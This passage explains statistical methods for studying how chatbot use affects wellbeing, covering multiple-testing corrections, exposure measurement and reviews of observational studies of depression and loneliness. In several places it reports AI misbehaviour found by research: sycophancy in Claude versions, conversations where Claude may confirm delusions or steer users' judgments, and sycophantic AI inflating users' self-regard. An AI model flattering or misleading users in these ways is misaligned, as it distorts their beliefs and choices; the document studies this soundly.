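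1. The team leaves everyone's chatbot use and January characteristics as they are and creates artificial July outcomes. Each person gets the scores that the regressions predict for them, plus the prediction errors of a participant drawn at random. All 20 errors come from the same participant, which preserves the correlations among outcomes.
2. It refits the regressions to the artificial data and subtracts the original estimates from the new ones. The differences are due to chance alone. Dividing each by its standard error gives 20 test statistics.
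3. It records the largest of the 20, ignoring signs, and repeats the process thousands of times. The value that this maximum exceeds in only 5 per cent of the repetitions becomes the cut-off.
4. It declares positive every outcome whose original test statistic exceeds the cut-off. It then removes those outcomes, calculates a new cut-off for the rest, and continues until nothing more passes.

The first cut-off would be about 3.0, close to Bonferroni's, if the 20 outcomes were independent, and 1.96, the usual cut-off for a single test, if they were identical. Mathur and VanderWeele (2023) warn in *New metrics for multiple testing with correlated outcomes* that resampling by randomly shuffling the July scores among participants would also break the link between those scores and the January characteristics, and could give the wrong cut-off.

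Mathur and VanderWeele use the same resampling to judge the results as a whole. In each repetition they count how many outcomes reach p < 0.05 by chance, and the range that covers 95 per cent of the counts is the null interval. In their example, ten of a study's 40 outcomes are positive, when chance alone would produce two on average. If the tests were independent, the null interval would run only from 0 to about 5. But if strong correlations widen it to between 0 and 11, ten positives are within the range expected by chance. Eighteen would exceed the upper limit by seven, giving seven of what they call "excess hits". Under certain conditions, the number of excess hits is also a lower bound on the number of real associations, and the bound is correct at least 95 per cent of the time. Researchers still need a correction like Romano-Wolf to identify which associations are real. There is not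 yet a general method for the resampling in logistic and similar regressions, so researchers have to leave outcomes such as whether someone sleeps badly out of the count.

### An example: parental warmth

VanderWeele and colleagues demonstrate these methods with data from Midlife in the United States, a long-running survey. In 1995–96 participants recalled how warm their parents had been, and in 2004–06 they answered questions about 24 outcomes. Seventeen were continuous scores: 13 scales, such as life satisfaction and autonomy, three averages for emotional, social and psychological wellbeing, and one overall flourishing score. The other seven were yes-or-no outcomes, including depression, smoking and obesity. The survey had recruited siblings and twins, and the researchers randomly picked one person from each set of siblings. The published version gives the sample as 2,948, as do the tables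 in the 2018 manuscript, so the figure of 2,984 in the manuscript's text is probably a slip.

After the researchers controlled for childhood circumstances, people whose recalled parental warmth was one SD higher scored 0.20 SD higher on overall flourishing (95 per cent confidence interval 0.16 to 0.24). The largest association with any single scale was 0.23 SD, for positive relations with others. All 24 estimates were in the favourable direction. Eighteen were significant at the 0.05 level, and 17 of those were also significant at the 0.01 level.

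VanderWeele and colleagues write that 17 associations remained significant after the Bonferroni correction, which required a p-value below about 0.002. Their table shows only 16, because the p-value for "any other drug use" is 0.006, which is below 0.01 but above the corrected threshold. The 16 are depression and 15 of the 17 continuous scores. The same 15 scores were significant under the Romano-Wolf procedure, which they could apply only to the continuous scores. The other two scores, purpose in life and seeing society as meaningful, were not significant even before correction.

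If parental warmth had no association with any of the 17 continuous scores, chance would produce an average of 0.85 positives at the 0.05 level. The null interval, which is the range of positives expected by chance, was 0 to 5, compared with about 0 to 3 if the tests had been independent. There were 15 positives, 10 more than the interval's upper limit, so 10 were excess hits. At the 0.01 level, the null interval was 0 to 2 and there were 13 excess hits.

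Chance is clearly a poor explanation for these results, and the choice of correction made little difference. But the 13 excess hits are not 13 separate discoveries, because four of the 17 scores are combinations of the others. Corrections also don't remove recall bias. Adults who are doing well may remember their parents as warmer than they were, which would produce favourable associations with every outcome. A chatbot study would have the same weakness if it asked lonely people to remember how much they had used a chatbot.

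### Should researchers correct at all?

Kenneth Rothman, the first editor of the journal *Epidemiology*, made the best-known case against correction in a 1990 paper arguing that no adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons. *Dealing with multiple testing* (2020) calls his objection the clearest one. Rothman argued that a stricter threshold prevents false positives but also misses real effects. He also objected that routine correction assumes chance is the default explanation for everything in a dataset. He thought that scientists study nature because they expect to find regularities in it, and that they should be willing to follow leads that may turn out to be wrong.

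Perneger (1998), in *What's wrong with Bonferroni adjustments*, compared a corrected study to a doctor who orders 20 laboratory tests and learns only that some are abnormal. Frane later replied that this comparison describes a single test of all the outcomes together. The Bonferroni correction instead identifies particular outcomes, and it limits the family-wise error rate even when some effects are real and others are not, a property called strong control. This also answers part of Rothman's case, because the correction is useful even to someone who is sure that the chatbot affects *something*.

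Vansteelandt and Dukes propose a procedure in which researchers can read the individual results uncorrected if a global test is significant. This procedure lacks strong control. Suppose a chatbot greatly increases loneliness and affects none of the 19 other outcomes. The global test will nearly always be significant, and the 19 uncorrected tests then have a 62 per cent chance of producing at least one false positive if they are independent. Vansteelandt and Dukes acknowledge that researchers have to be content with weak control, which covers only the case where the exposure affects nothing.

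Rubin (2024), in *Inconsistent multiple testing corrections*, accepts that the family-wise error rate suits a joint claim, such as "the chatbot affects loneliness or sleep", but calls it a fallacy to use that rate for a conclusion about loneliness alone. This seems right for a researcher who set out to study loneliness and would have reported the result whatever it was. In an outcome-wide study, though, people tend to look for the smallest p-values, and loneliness may make the headline only because it stood out among 20 outcomes. In that case, the other 19 tests affect how surprising the result is.

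VanderWeele and colleagues want researchers to report exact p-values in every paper and say which ones pass the corrected thresholds. They would still discuss results that fall short, since p-values of 0.04 and 0.06 are nearly equal as evidence. They also find it inconsistent that researchers can publish 20 outcomes in 20 papers without correction but are asked to correct if they publish the same results in one. They think strong evidence usually comes from several studies, and they would treat the first outcome-wide analysis of an exposure as exploratory and later ones as confirmatory.

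The dispute over whether to correct for multiple tests matters less in large studies. In a related analysis of parental warmth with 3,929 people and 24 outcomes, an estimate had to exceed 0.061 to be significant without correction and 0.095 with Bonferroni. With 10,000 people, the thresholds would be 0.038 and 0.060. VanderWeele and colleagues reasonably doubt that effects between the two thresholds are often important. But in a trial with 100 people in each group, the thresholds would be roughly 0.28 and 0.44 SD, and many effects worth knowing about lie between them or below both.

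The case for correcting for multiple tests is weaker when monitoring a chatbot for harm, because missing a harm may be much worse than investigating a false alarm. Suppose a chatbot harms two of 20 outcomes, and the study has an 80 per cent chance of detecting each at the 0.05 level. Without correction, the team can expect to detect 1.6 of the two harms and get 0.9 false positives from the other 18 outcomes. With a Bonferroni correction, it can expect to detect only 0.8 harms and get 0.05 false positives. The correction avoids about 0.86 false positives but misses about 0.78 more harms, so the team should prefer the uncorrected tests if a missed harm is more than about 1.1 times as bad as a false positive. If the chatbot harmed only one outcome, a missed harm would have to be more than 2.3 times as bad.

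False alarms are a problem, especially if the team repeats the analysis every month, because staff who have chased a dozen of them may stop taking the next one seriously. Controlling the false discovery rate is a reasonable compromise, and Glickman, Rao and Schultz (2014), in *False discovery rate control is a recommended alternative to Bonferroni-type adjustments*, favour it for health studies in general. *10 Things You Need to Know About Multiple Comparisons*, a guide from EGAP, a network of political scientists, reports a simulation with 25 real effects and 25 null ones. Benjamini-Hochberg, which controls the false discovery rate, declared 22 results positive, while the stricter Holm and Bonferroni methods declared 11 and 8. The guide notes that researchers commonly use the false discovery rate to explore and the family-wise rate to confirm. A chatbot team could likewise treat results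 that pass Benjamini-Hochberg as signals and test them more strictly on new data.

A strict correction also suits a company that hopes to find no harm. If loneliness rises with a p-value of 0.01 and the threshold is 0.0025, the company can truthfully report no significant increase. Any claim of safety should therefore include the confidence interval, which shows how large an increase is still consistent with the data. For claims of benefit, the strict correction is the safer choice because the company would prefer a lenient one.

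### Reducing the number of tests

A team can sort its 20 outcomes into families, such as relationships, mood, health and work, and correct for multiple tests within each family instead of across all 20. With five outcomes per family, the Bonferroni threshold becomes 0.01 instead of 0.0025. However, four independent families, each with a 5 per cent error rate, together have a 19 per cent chance of at least one false positive. That may be acceptable if different people act on each family's results, but less so if the company intends to advertise whichever family looks best.

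Researchers can also combine a family of outcomes into one index. In a method EGAP attributes to Kling, Liebman and Katz, they reverse scores where necessary so that higher is always better, put every outcome on a common scale and take the average. If five outcomes correlate at 0.25 and the chatbot improves each by 0.10 SD, the index improves by 0.16 of its own SD, because averaging cancels some of the noise. Researchers are more likely to detect this effect than the smaller effect on any single outcome, and they need only one test. Another method, from Anderson, gives less weight to outcomes that largely duplicate others.

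An index works badly when effects differ across outcomes. If the chatbot improves only one of the five outcomes by 0.10 SD, the index moves by 0.03 SD. If it eases distress in the evening but reduces time with friends, the two effects may cancel, and the team will miss the pattern that an outcome-wide study is supposed to reveal. In Bishop's simulations, a composite detected more when an intervention affected all the outcomes fairly evenly, while separate tests with a correction for correlation were better suited to uneven effects. A chatbot's effects are likely to be uneven across areas of life, though perhaps less so within one family of outcomes, such as several measures of mood.

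Clinical trials usually have a single primary outcome, as the CONSORT reporting guidelines recommend, but Bishop cites a review of 209 neurology and psychiatry trials in which 60 had more than one, and 45 of those 60 made no correction for multiple testing. Researchers can also test several outcomes by ranking them by importance. They test the most important outcome at 0.05, move to the next only if that result is positive, and stop at the first failure. The family-wise rate stays at 5 per cent without dividing the threshold among the outcomes, because a false positive can occur only if the first unaffected outcome in the ranking passes its test.

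The effects a team can claim depend on the order, however. Suppose a team ranks four outcomes and then gets these p-values, listed in ranked order: loneliness 0.019, time with friends 0.028, sleep 0.12 and anxiety 0.0004. It can claim effects on loneliness and time with friends, but it has to stop at sleep, so it cannot claim the effect on anxiety, even though the evidence for that effect is the strongest. Ranking therefore suits a trial that follows up a known concern better than it suits a search for unexpected harms.

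A team could test one index per family of outcomes and also publish every separate outcome with its uncorrected p-value. Whatever it chooses, it has to fix the families before seeing the data, because their size affects which results are significant. For example, a fall in time with friends with a p-value of 0.012 would be significant in a family of four outcomes, where the Bonferroni threshold is 0.0125, but not in a family of five, where the threshold is 0.01.

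## What counts as exposure to a chatbot, and which outcomes should be measured?

The university team defines exposure as using a chatbot on most days in April, which groups people who draft emails with one together with people who confide in one every night. Any effect the team estimates is an average over both kinds of user, so it can change if their proportions change.

Suppose chatbots have no effect on loneliness among people who use them for work but raise it by 0.20 SD among people who use them for company. If 30 per cent of users use them for company, the average effect is 0.06 SD. If that share grows to 50 per cent, the average rises to 0.10 SD, and a team monitoring the product might wrongly blame a new model for the increase. The mix of uses can shift this quickly. According to the Harvard Gazette (2025), work and personal messages were equally common on ChatGPT's consumer plans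 in June 2024, and a year later nearly three-quarters were personal.

### Choosing the exposure

The simplest measure of exposure is whether someone uses a chatbot. It is useful for people deciding whether to use one, but the effect depends on what they would do instead. A woman who asks a chatbot about her marriage might otherwise have asked her sister, a search engine or nobody. Non-users are also becoming unusual. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of monthly users of conversational AI at more than a billion, and people who still avoid it may differ from everyone else in ways a survey does not capture.

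If the exposure is the amount of use, the team compares potential outcomes such as Y(60) and Y(10), a person's loneliness in July if they used the chatbot for 60 or 10 minutes a day. A simple linear regression assumes that every extra minute has the same effect. This is doubtful, because VanderWeele and Teubner expect some products to help up to a threshold and do harm beyond it. For such a product, the fitted line could be flat, and the team would miss both the benefit and the harm. The team can avoid this by estimating the effect separately for several bands of use, though the heaviest band will contain few people.

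When researchers separate chatbot use by purpose, the variables they include in a regression determine which effect they estimate. A regression that includes companionship minutes and work minutes separately estimates the effect of *adding* half an hour of companionship to someone's day. If it includes companionship minutes and total minutes, it estimates the effect of *replacing* half an hour of other chatbot use with companionship. A parent deciding whether to allow a companion app needs the first estimate, while a designer trying to steer existing users towards other topics needs the second.

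The categories also need care, because "personal" messages in the ChatGPT figures include shopping questions. Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, found in *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) that only about 6 per cent of conversations sought advice on what the user should do in their own life. About half of those were about health or careers, and 12 per cent were about relationships.

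In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) compared 398,707 conversations and found most signs of emotional engagement three to ten times as often in voice as in text. In a related trial that assigned people to voice or text, voice users did not clearly show more of these signs. People who want an emotional conversation probably choose voice, so a study of voice as an exposure has to control for why people chose it.

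A company may care most about the model version, because it can change that. It can measure the effect on users of replacing version A with version B, Y(B) − Y(A), without studying any non-users. Versions can differ a good deal. Anthropic had two successive models continue real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree with or praise the user. On relationship questions, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6. A study that records only "uses Claude" treats the two versions as the same exposure.

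Comparing rival products is harder because they attract different people. In *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026), people whose main assistant was Claude were 33 years old on average, compared with 38 for ChatGPT and 42 for Gemini. The share earning over $100,000 was 20 percentage points higher among Claude's users than among Gemini's.

### Self-reports and server logs

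People are poor judges of how much they use their devices. *Stress and Mood Associations With Smartphone Use in University Students* cites a meta-analysis in which fewer than 10 per cent of self-reports of screen time came within 5 per cent of the logged time. The 319 students in *Systematic Bias in Self-Reported Social Media Use* reported an average of 146 minutes a day on social media, but their logged average was 102.

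If such errors are random, they usually shrink the estimated effect. In a simple linear model,

estimated effect = true effect × V / (V + E)

where V is the variance of real use among people with the same January characteristics and E is the variance of the reporting error. If real use has a variance of 400 and the error has a variance of 100, a regression without controls recovers 80 per cent of the effect. But if the January characteristics predict three-quarters of the variation in use, V falls to 100 and the team recovers only half. The long list of controls that protects the study from confounding therefore makes it more vulnerable to reporting errors.

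Errors in self-reported use may not be random. *Problematic Smartphone Usage in Singaporean University Students* cites a review that found larger errors among people who were more depressed or lonely. If lonely people overstate their chatbot use, use will appear to predict loneliness even when it has no effect. Controlling for January loneliness helps, but it doesn't correct for people who became lonely in February and exaggerated their use in April.

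There is less evidence about chatbots specifically. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), people predicted that they would use AI for 33 per cent of a set of simple tasks but used it for 47 per cent. Cheng and colleagues' comparison is more relevant to surveys, because survey respondents have to recall their use rather than predict it. They asked 52 regular users of ChatGPT or Claude to rank the ways they used AI for personal questions, then checked the rankings against chat histories that the same people had donated. Only 12 correctly named their most frequent use. As a group, participants ranked asking the AI to make a decision third, although it was the most common use, and ranked asking it to help them deliberate second, although it was second to last. Some of the mismatch may come from the classifier that labelled the chats, but nearly all the participants accepted its report as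 accurate.

This is a problem for the university team, because purpose is probably the most important thing to know about someone's use, and people misremember it badly. Logs would help, but they are incomplete too, and researchers have to estimate even the minutes of use. Phang and colleagues counted the gap between two messages if it was under a minute and otherwise counted 15 seconds, so five minutes spent absorbing a painful reply counted as 15 seconds.

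A company's logs also cover only its own product. The 237 respondents in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a fairly tech-savvy sample, used an average of about two of the seven AI models listed. If a chatbot raises loneliness by 0.10 SD, and 40 per cent of the people its maker counts as non-users are using a rival with the same effect, the company will find an effect of only 0.06 SD. This is a fair estimate of what its product adds when rivals are available, but it understates the effect of using a chatbot compared with using none.

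Researchers can at least ask participants about their use of other chatbots. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) collected ChatGPT histories and asked which other chatbots people used more than once a month, but did not collect logs from those chatbots. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised chatbots, controlled for outside AI use and found that this did not change which differences between experimental conditions were significant at the 0.05 level. That is reassuring for an experiment, where outside use should be similar across conditions, but in an observational study, people who use one chatbot heavily may well use others heavily too.

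### An outcome battery

*Flourishing Measure* (VanderWeele, 2017) has two questions on each of six areas of life, all scored from 0 to 10. VanderWeele and Teubner suggest using it to evaluate AI products. It is a sensible core for a chatbot study because it takes a couple of minutes and covers areas that a study of loneliness or productivity would skip. The battery below adds the four outcomes that Phang and colleagues used in their trial.

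| Outcome | Scale | Example question or content |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness | Flourishing measure | "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?" |
| Health | Flourishing measure | "How would you rate your overall mental health?" |
| Meaning | Flourishing measure | "I understand my purpose in life" |
| Character | Flourishing measure | "I always act to promote good in all circumstances…" |
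| Relationships | Flourishing measure | "My relationships are as satisfying as I would want them to be" |
| Financial stability | Flourishing measure | "How often do you worry about safety, food, or housing?" |
| Loneliness | ULS-8, a short UCLA loneliness scale | "I lack companionship" |
| Social contact | LSNS-6, the Lubben Social Network Scale | How many relatives the person sees or hears from each month |
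| Emotional dependence | ADS-9, the Affective Dependence Scale | Intense longing, subordination to the other party, loss of autonomy |
| Problematic use | PCUS, the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale | Preoccupation, withdrawal symptoms, loss of control |

Harvard's Human Flourishing Program reports a reliability (Cronbach's alpha) of 0.89 for the ten questions on the first five areas and 0.86 for all 12, which means that people who score high on one question tend to score high on the others. That is a reason to trust the total score, but the total could hide a chatbot's effects on individual areas. During the pandemic, for example, Americans' scores fell much further for happiness, health and financial stability than for meaning, character or relationships. The program advises reporting the six areas separately.

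The team should use the two scales about the chatbot itself only for comparisons among users, such as voice against text or one version against another. Someone who never uses ChatGPT cannot be preoccupied with it, so a comparison of users with non-users would show that using ChatGPT increases problematic ChatGPT use. The ADS-9 also comes from research on dependence between people and includes items on things like longing for a partner. Rewording it for a chatbot is reasonable, but the reworded scale needs its own validation.

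The measures should include behaviour as well as feelings. Zhang and colleagues asked how much time per day people had spent with others in person over the past week, with six answers from "less than 10 minutes" to "more than 3 hours". A question like this is less open to interpretation than one about whether someone's relationships are satisfying. But the top answer is too broad, because someone who cut back from six hours a day to four would choose it both times.

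### Satisfaction, engagement and wellbeing

In the MIT Media Lab's survey of 1,025 Americans, *State of AI & Human Flourishing 2026* (2026), 79 per cent said AI had been a positive influence on their life overall and about 4 per cent said it had been negative. These answers are useful, but they don't measure a change in anyone's wellbeing, because each person is guessing how their life would have differed without AI. The French participants who enjoyed their daily chats but ended the month lonelier might also have answered positively.

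Engagement is an even worse stand-in for wellbeing. Time spent with a chatbot measures exposure, so a company that counts it as a benefit assumes that use is good for users, which is what the study should test. Engagement can also exceed what users want. After seeing a report on their chat histories, 23 of the 52 participants in Cheng and colleagues' study said they used AI more than they would like, and only four said they used it less.

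Companies also collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which show whether someone liked a conversation at the time. Anthropic's research gives reason to doubt that the ratings show much more.

### Anthropic's study of disempowerment

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for conversations in which Claude might leave people with false beliefs, judgments that were not really their own, or actions at odds with their values. The researchers analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025. One AI model filtered out those with no bearing on the question, such as purely technical requests, and a stronger model rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on three measures:

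- reality distortion potential, as when Claude confirms a user's delusion that the government is watching them;
- value judgment distortion potential, as when a user lets Claude decide whether their partner is a bad person;
- action distortion potential, as when a user has Claude script every message to a romantic interest and sends the scripts unchanged.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe reality distortion potential, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle included a moderate or severe case of some kind, compared with less than 1 per cent of those on software development. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for example in an acute crisis.

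Potential harm does not always become actual harm, because a person can read bad advice and ignore it. Sharma and colleagues therefore also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message that Claude had drafted. They found signs of actual reality distortion in 0.048 per cent of conversations and of actual action distortion in 0.018 per cent. They think these figures are probably underestimates, since someone who regrets a message may never come back to tell Claude.

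The ratings came from a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations on which users had given feedback. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average when a conversation had moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion. Ratings were also above average where users appeared to have adopted a false belief, but well below average where they seemed to have acted or judged against their own values. This makes sense, because people who regret sending a message know that something went wrong, while people who have come to believe something false do not. A company that used thumbs-up ratings to measure wellbeing would count some of these false beliefs as successes.

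In the feedback data, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. Anthropic had released new models shortly before, but Sharma and colleagues don't attribute the rise to them. The increase took place over months, and users may have become more willing to confide, or different users may have started leaving feedback.

The AI's ratings fell within one severity level of a human's more than 95 per cent of the time, but this is weaker agreement than it sounds, because on a four-level scale it counts "severe" as agreeing with "moderate". The study also rated each conversation separately and did not follow users over time, so we can infer little from its rates about how many people are at risk. If every user had 100 conversations a year, a rate of 0.076 per cent could mean that 7.6 per cent of users had one such conversation each,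 or that 0.076 per cent of users had only such conversations.

### OpenAI's study of emotional use

Phang and colleagues' platform study, from ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, followed individual users. They chose two groups of people who used Advanced Voice Mode, ChatGPT's feature for spoken conversation, in late 2024. The "power users" ranked among the top 1,000 by number of voice messages on at least one day. The control group was a random sample of the feature's users.

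A language model applied 25 classifiers to the conversations, each a question such as whether the user was seeking emotional support. Five were broad, covering loneliness, vulnerability, self-esteem, problematic use and dependence. Of the 20 narrower ones, 12 concerned the user's messages, six the chatbot's, and two an exchange between them. The model applied a narrow classifier only if a related broad one was positive. The researchers ran about 36 million classifications on just over 3 million conversations. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) refers to nearly 40 million "interactions", which is probably a count of classifications.

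Most of the roughly 6,000 power users who chatted mainly in English rarely triggered most classifiers. The top tenth triggered them regularly, and a few people did so in more than half of their conversations. A change in this group would barely affect an average over all users, so a monitoring team should estimate effects for heavy emotional users separately.

The researchers also showed users an 11-question pop-up survey and received 4,076 responses, 2,333 from the control group and 1,743 from power users. They linked survey answers to classifier results by internal user ID. This comparison covered only about 400 people because it required a completed survey and mostly English conversations. Those who considered ChatGPT a friend were more likely to express affection to it, treat it as human and seek its support.

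This suggests that the classifiers detect something real. But most of the survey questions were about people's relationship with ChatGPT, such as whether they would be upset to lose access. One question was whether ChatGPT had changed their desire to interact with other people, but the survey had no loneliness scale, life satisfaction measure, or baseline for comparison. Advanced Voice Mode was also available only on phones at first, while the survey pop-up appeared only on the website, so people who never used the website could not respond.

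Long conversations can mislead classifiers that check one message at a time. If a classifier wrongly flags 1 per cent of messages, and a single flag marks the whole conversation, it will mark 10 per cent of 10-message conversations and 63 per cent of 100-message ones. Heavy users, who tend to have longer conversations, would look more emotional for no other reason. In the platform study the model judged each conversation as a whole, but in the trial it went message by message. As a check on the trial, Phang and colleagues calculated a score for each longer conversation:

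adjusted score = 1 − C(N − m, K) / C(N, K)

Here N is the number of messages checked, m is the number flagged, and C(N, K) is the number of ways to choose K messages from N. The score is the chance that K randomly chosen messages include at least one flagged message. With K = 10, one flag in 100 messages gives a score of 0.10 instead of 1. The heaviest users scored somewhat lower after the adjustment, but the overall pattern stayed the same.

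### What conversations and surveys can miss

A classifier detects what people write or say to a chatbot. If a man stops mentioning his loneliness, he may have made friends, lost trust in the chatbot or moved to a rival app. Anthropic acknowledges a similar limit in its study of personal guidance, where the transcripts do not show whether Claude changed anyone's mind or whom they would have asked instead. For an outcome-wide study, classifiers are more useful for measuring exposure than outcomes. They can show how often a chatbot flatters someone or that person asks it to make a decision, and a survey can then measure how the person is doing.

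Surveys have a subtler weakness, because using a chatbot could change how people answer the questions. If it shifts their answers without changing their lives, the team will estimate

effect on reported wellbeing = effect on wellbeing + effect on how people answer

Someone who talks to a chatbot every night might disagree with "I lack companionship" because they count the chatbot as a companion. VanderWeele and Teubner worry that companion chatbots create unrealistic expectations of friends and partners. If they do, users may rate their relationships as less satisfying when their friends treat them no differently, though that disappointment would itself be a harm.

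The character questions may be the most susceptible to this problem. Cheng and colleagues cite research in which sycophantic AI inflated people's opinion of their own abilities and made them less willing to apologise after a conflict. A user affected this way could behave worse and still rate themselves higher on always acting to promote good. Some participants may even have the chatbot fill in the questionnaire, though *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* suggests that few do.

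The team can reduce these problems by writing "other people" in any question that could otherwise be read as including chatbots, and by asking about things that are easy to count, such as evenings out or days off sick. It can also ask everyone to rate the loneliness of the same fictional person. If users' and non-users' ratings are similar in January but differ in July, chatbot use may have changed what users mean by "lonely". For a few participants, the team could ask a friend or partner whether the participant has become harder to reach.

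## What have observational studies of chatbot users found?

People who use AI every day report slightly more symptoms of depression than people who never use it. Studies that follow the same people over time have found weaker and less consistent associations, and it is unclear how much of the difference AI causes.

### A survey of 20,847 adults

*Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) analysed an online survey of 20,847 people from April and May 2025. The study measured exposure with a single question about how often people used artificial intelligence, with seven options from "never" to "multiple times a day". About 10 per cent used it at least daily, and 54 per cent never used it.

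The main outcome was the PHQ-9, a questionnaire that asks how often each of nine symptoms of depression has bothered someone in the past two weeks. Scores run from 0 to 27, and a one-step increase in the frequency of one symptom adds one point. After controls for age, gender, education, income, race and ethnicity, and urban or rural residence, people who used AI every day scored 1.08 points higher than people who never did (95 per cent confidence interval 0.55 to 1.62). Those who used it several times a day scored 0.86 points higher (0.35 to 1.37). These differences are 0.16 and 0.13 standard deviations.

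Perlis and colleagues also report that daily users had 1.29 times the odds of at least moderate depression. The odds ratio makes the difference look larger than it is. Among people who used AI less than daily, 25.9 per cent had at least moderate depression. Multiplying their odds by 1.29 gives 31.1 per cent, or about five more people in every hundred.

The association appeared among people aged 25 to 44 and was slightly larger among those aged 45 to 64. It was not significant among 18- to 24-year-olds, although the paper's abstract describes it as particularly strong in younger users. Only 214 people in the youngest group used AI daily, so the survey could easily have missed an association there. Personal use predicted higher depression scores, while use for work or school did not. Personal use is a broad category, and an expert quoted by the Science Media Centre, a British organisation that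 collects scientists' comments for journalists, asked whether people were seeking emotional advice, looking up facts or improving their writing.

The researchers also found similar associations with anxiety and irritability. They used a significance threshold of 0.05 for every test, but correcting for three outcomes would not have changed the main result, because the confidence interval for daily use implies a p-value of about 0.0001. Chance is therefore a poor explanation, but confounding and reverse causation are both plausible. Daily users were richer and better educated than other people, which would normally predict less depression, but they were also younger, which would predict more. The survey didn't measure earlier depression or psychiatric diagnoses. As a single survey, it belongs at the bottom of VanderWeele and colleagues' ranking. Perlis and colleagues acknowledge that their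 results fit depression leading to AI use just as well as AI use leading to depression.

### Emulating a trial

Four months later, the same team published a study with a stronger design, a target trial emulation. In this design, researchers write the protocol for the randomised trial they would like to run, then follow it as closely as they can using existing data. The protocol specifies who is eligible, what each group does, when follow-up starts, and how to measure and compare the outcomes. Random assignment is the only part they cannot copy, so they use statistical adjustment instead.

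The method's main benefit is that it makes researchers define a clear question and start follow-up at the same point for everyone, though it has no special ability to remove confounding. *How work hours affect well-being*, for example, uses three waves of the New Zealand panel survey to estimate how the average wellbeing of 24,579 adults would change if they all worked ten hours more, or ten hours less, than they did. A chatbot study could estimate the effect of half an hour less chatbot companionship a day in the same way.

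Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026), in *Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes*, used three waves of survey data from June 2024 to January 2025. The trial they were copying would look roughly like this:

| Part of the protocol | Randomised trial | Emulation |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | US adults | 19,099 adults who answered the baseline survey |
| Groups | Told to use AI at least several times a week, or less often | Already reported using it that often (2,862 people), or less often |
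| Assignment | By chance | By the participants' own choice, with statistical weighting |
| Start of follow-up | The day of assignment | The baseline survey |
| Follow-up | Everyone, as far as possible | The 3,109 people who answered again |
| Outcome | Change in PHQ-9 score | Change in PHQ-9 score |

One use of weighting in a study like this is to make the groups more alike at the start. Suppose 20 out of every 100 people with a certain age, income and history of depression are frequent users. The researchers count each frequent user as 1/0.2 = 5 people and each of the others as 1/0.8 = 1.25 people. Both groups then contain the equivalent of 100 people with that profile, so the profile can no longer explain a difference between them.

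Weighting can also compensate for people who drop out. If only one in ten young frequent users answers the second survey, each one who does can be counted as ten. In this study 16.3 per cent of participants returned, so the average returner would have to represent about six people. The weighting works only if returners resemble the people they represent in ways the survey did not record. If frequent users who became depressed were especially likely to ignore the second survey, the study would make AI look safer than it is.

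In the weighted analysis, frequent users' depression scores changed by 0.18 points less than other people's (confidence interval −0.94 to 0.59). That is −0.03 standard deviations (−0.14 to 0.09), using the standard deviation from the later survey. Changing the definition of the outcome did not produce a significant effect either. The team also used causal forests, a machine-learning method, to look for groups of people in whom the effect was larger or smaller, and found no significant differences (p = 0.81).

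The interval excludes an increase as large as the one-point difference in the earlier survey, but the study could have missed a smaller effect. The interval's width implies a standard error of about 0.39 points, which gives the study only about a 25 per cent chance of detecting a true effect of half a point. Its chance of finding a subgroup with a different effect is probably even lower.

HMP Global Learning Network's *US Study Finds No Link Between AI Use and Depression* quotes the researchers as saying they cannot rule out substantial effects in a very small subset of people. If frequent use raised the scores of 2 per cent of users by five points and left everyone else unchanged, the average would rise by 0.1 points. That rise would be far too small for this study to detect, even though the harm to those users would be serious.

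The researchers also suggest that confounding may have produced the earlier cross-sectional associations. This is plausible, but the differences between their two papers are weak evidence for it. The survey took place in spring 2025, after the emulation's data collection had ended, and people may have been using different products in different ways by then. The survey also compared daily users with people who never used AI, whereas the emulation compared people who used it several times a week with everyone who used it less. An effect confined to daily users would therefore be diluted in the emulation.

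An emulation's reliability also depends on its subject. *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* compared 106 emulations of health interventions with the corresponding trials. On average they agreed closely, with the emulations' effect ratios about 3 per cent below the trials'. Individual pairs agreed less well, with a correlation of 0.58, and agreement was weaker where effects took time to appear. A treatment's effects are also easier to emulate when researchers know why doctors prescribed it, whereas people decide for themselves whether to use ChatGPT.

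Future chatbot studies could run separate analyses that exclude people who had depressive symptoms, or were taking antidepressants, when follow-up began. This would test whether the results depended on people who had turned to AI because they were already depressed. *Diet quality and depressive symptoms in older adults*, which emulated a trial of diets among Australians aged 70 and over, includes such analyses in its protocol.

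### Loneliness and chatbot use over a year

Folk and Dunn's *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* is better suited to separating cause from effect, because it measured both loneliness and chatbot use repeatedly. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* that 2,149 adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Australia completed at least one of four surveys, and 979 completed all four. The study also measured chatbot use more specifically than those by Perlis and colleagues, by asking participants how often in the past four months they had used chatbots for social purposes, such as companionship, regular conversation or advice on life decisions. In each survey, between 26 and 30 per cent had done so.

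People who were lonelier by either of the study's measures tended to use chatbots more four months later. More chatbot use predicted later loneliness only on the single question about emotional isolation, not on the broader scale of social connection.

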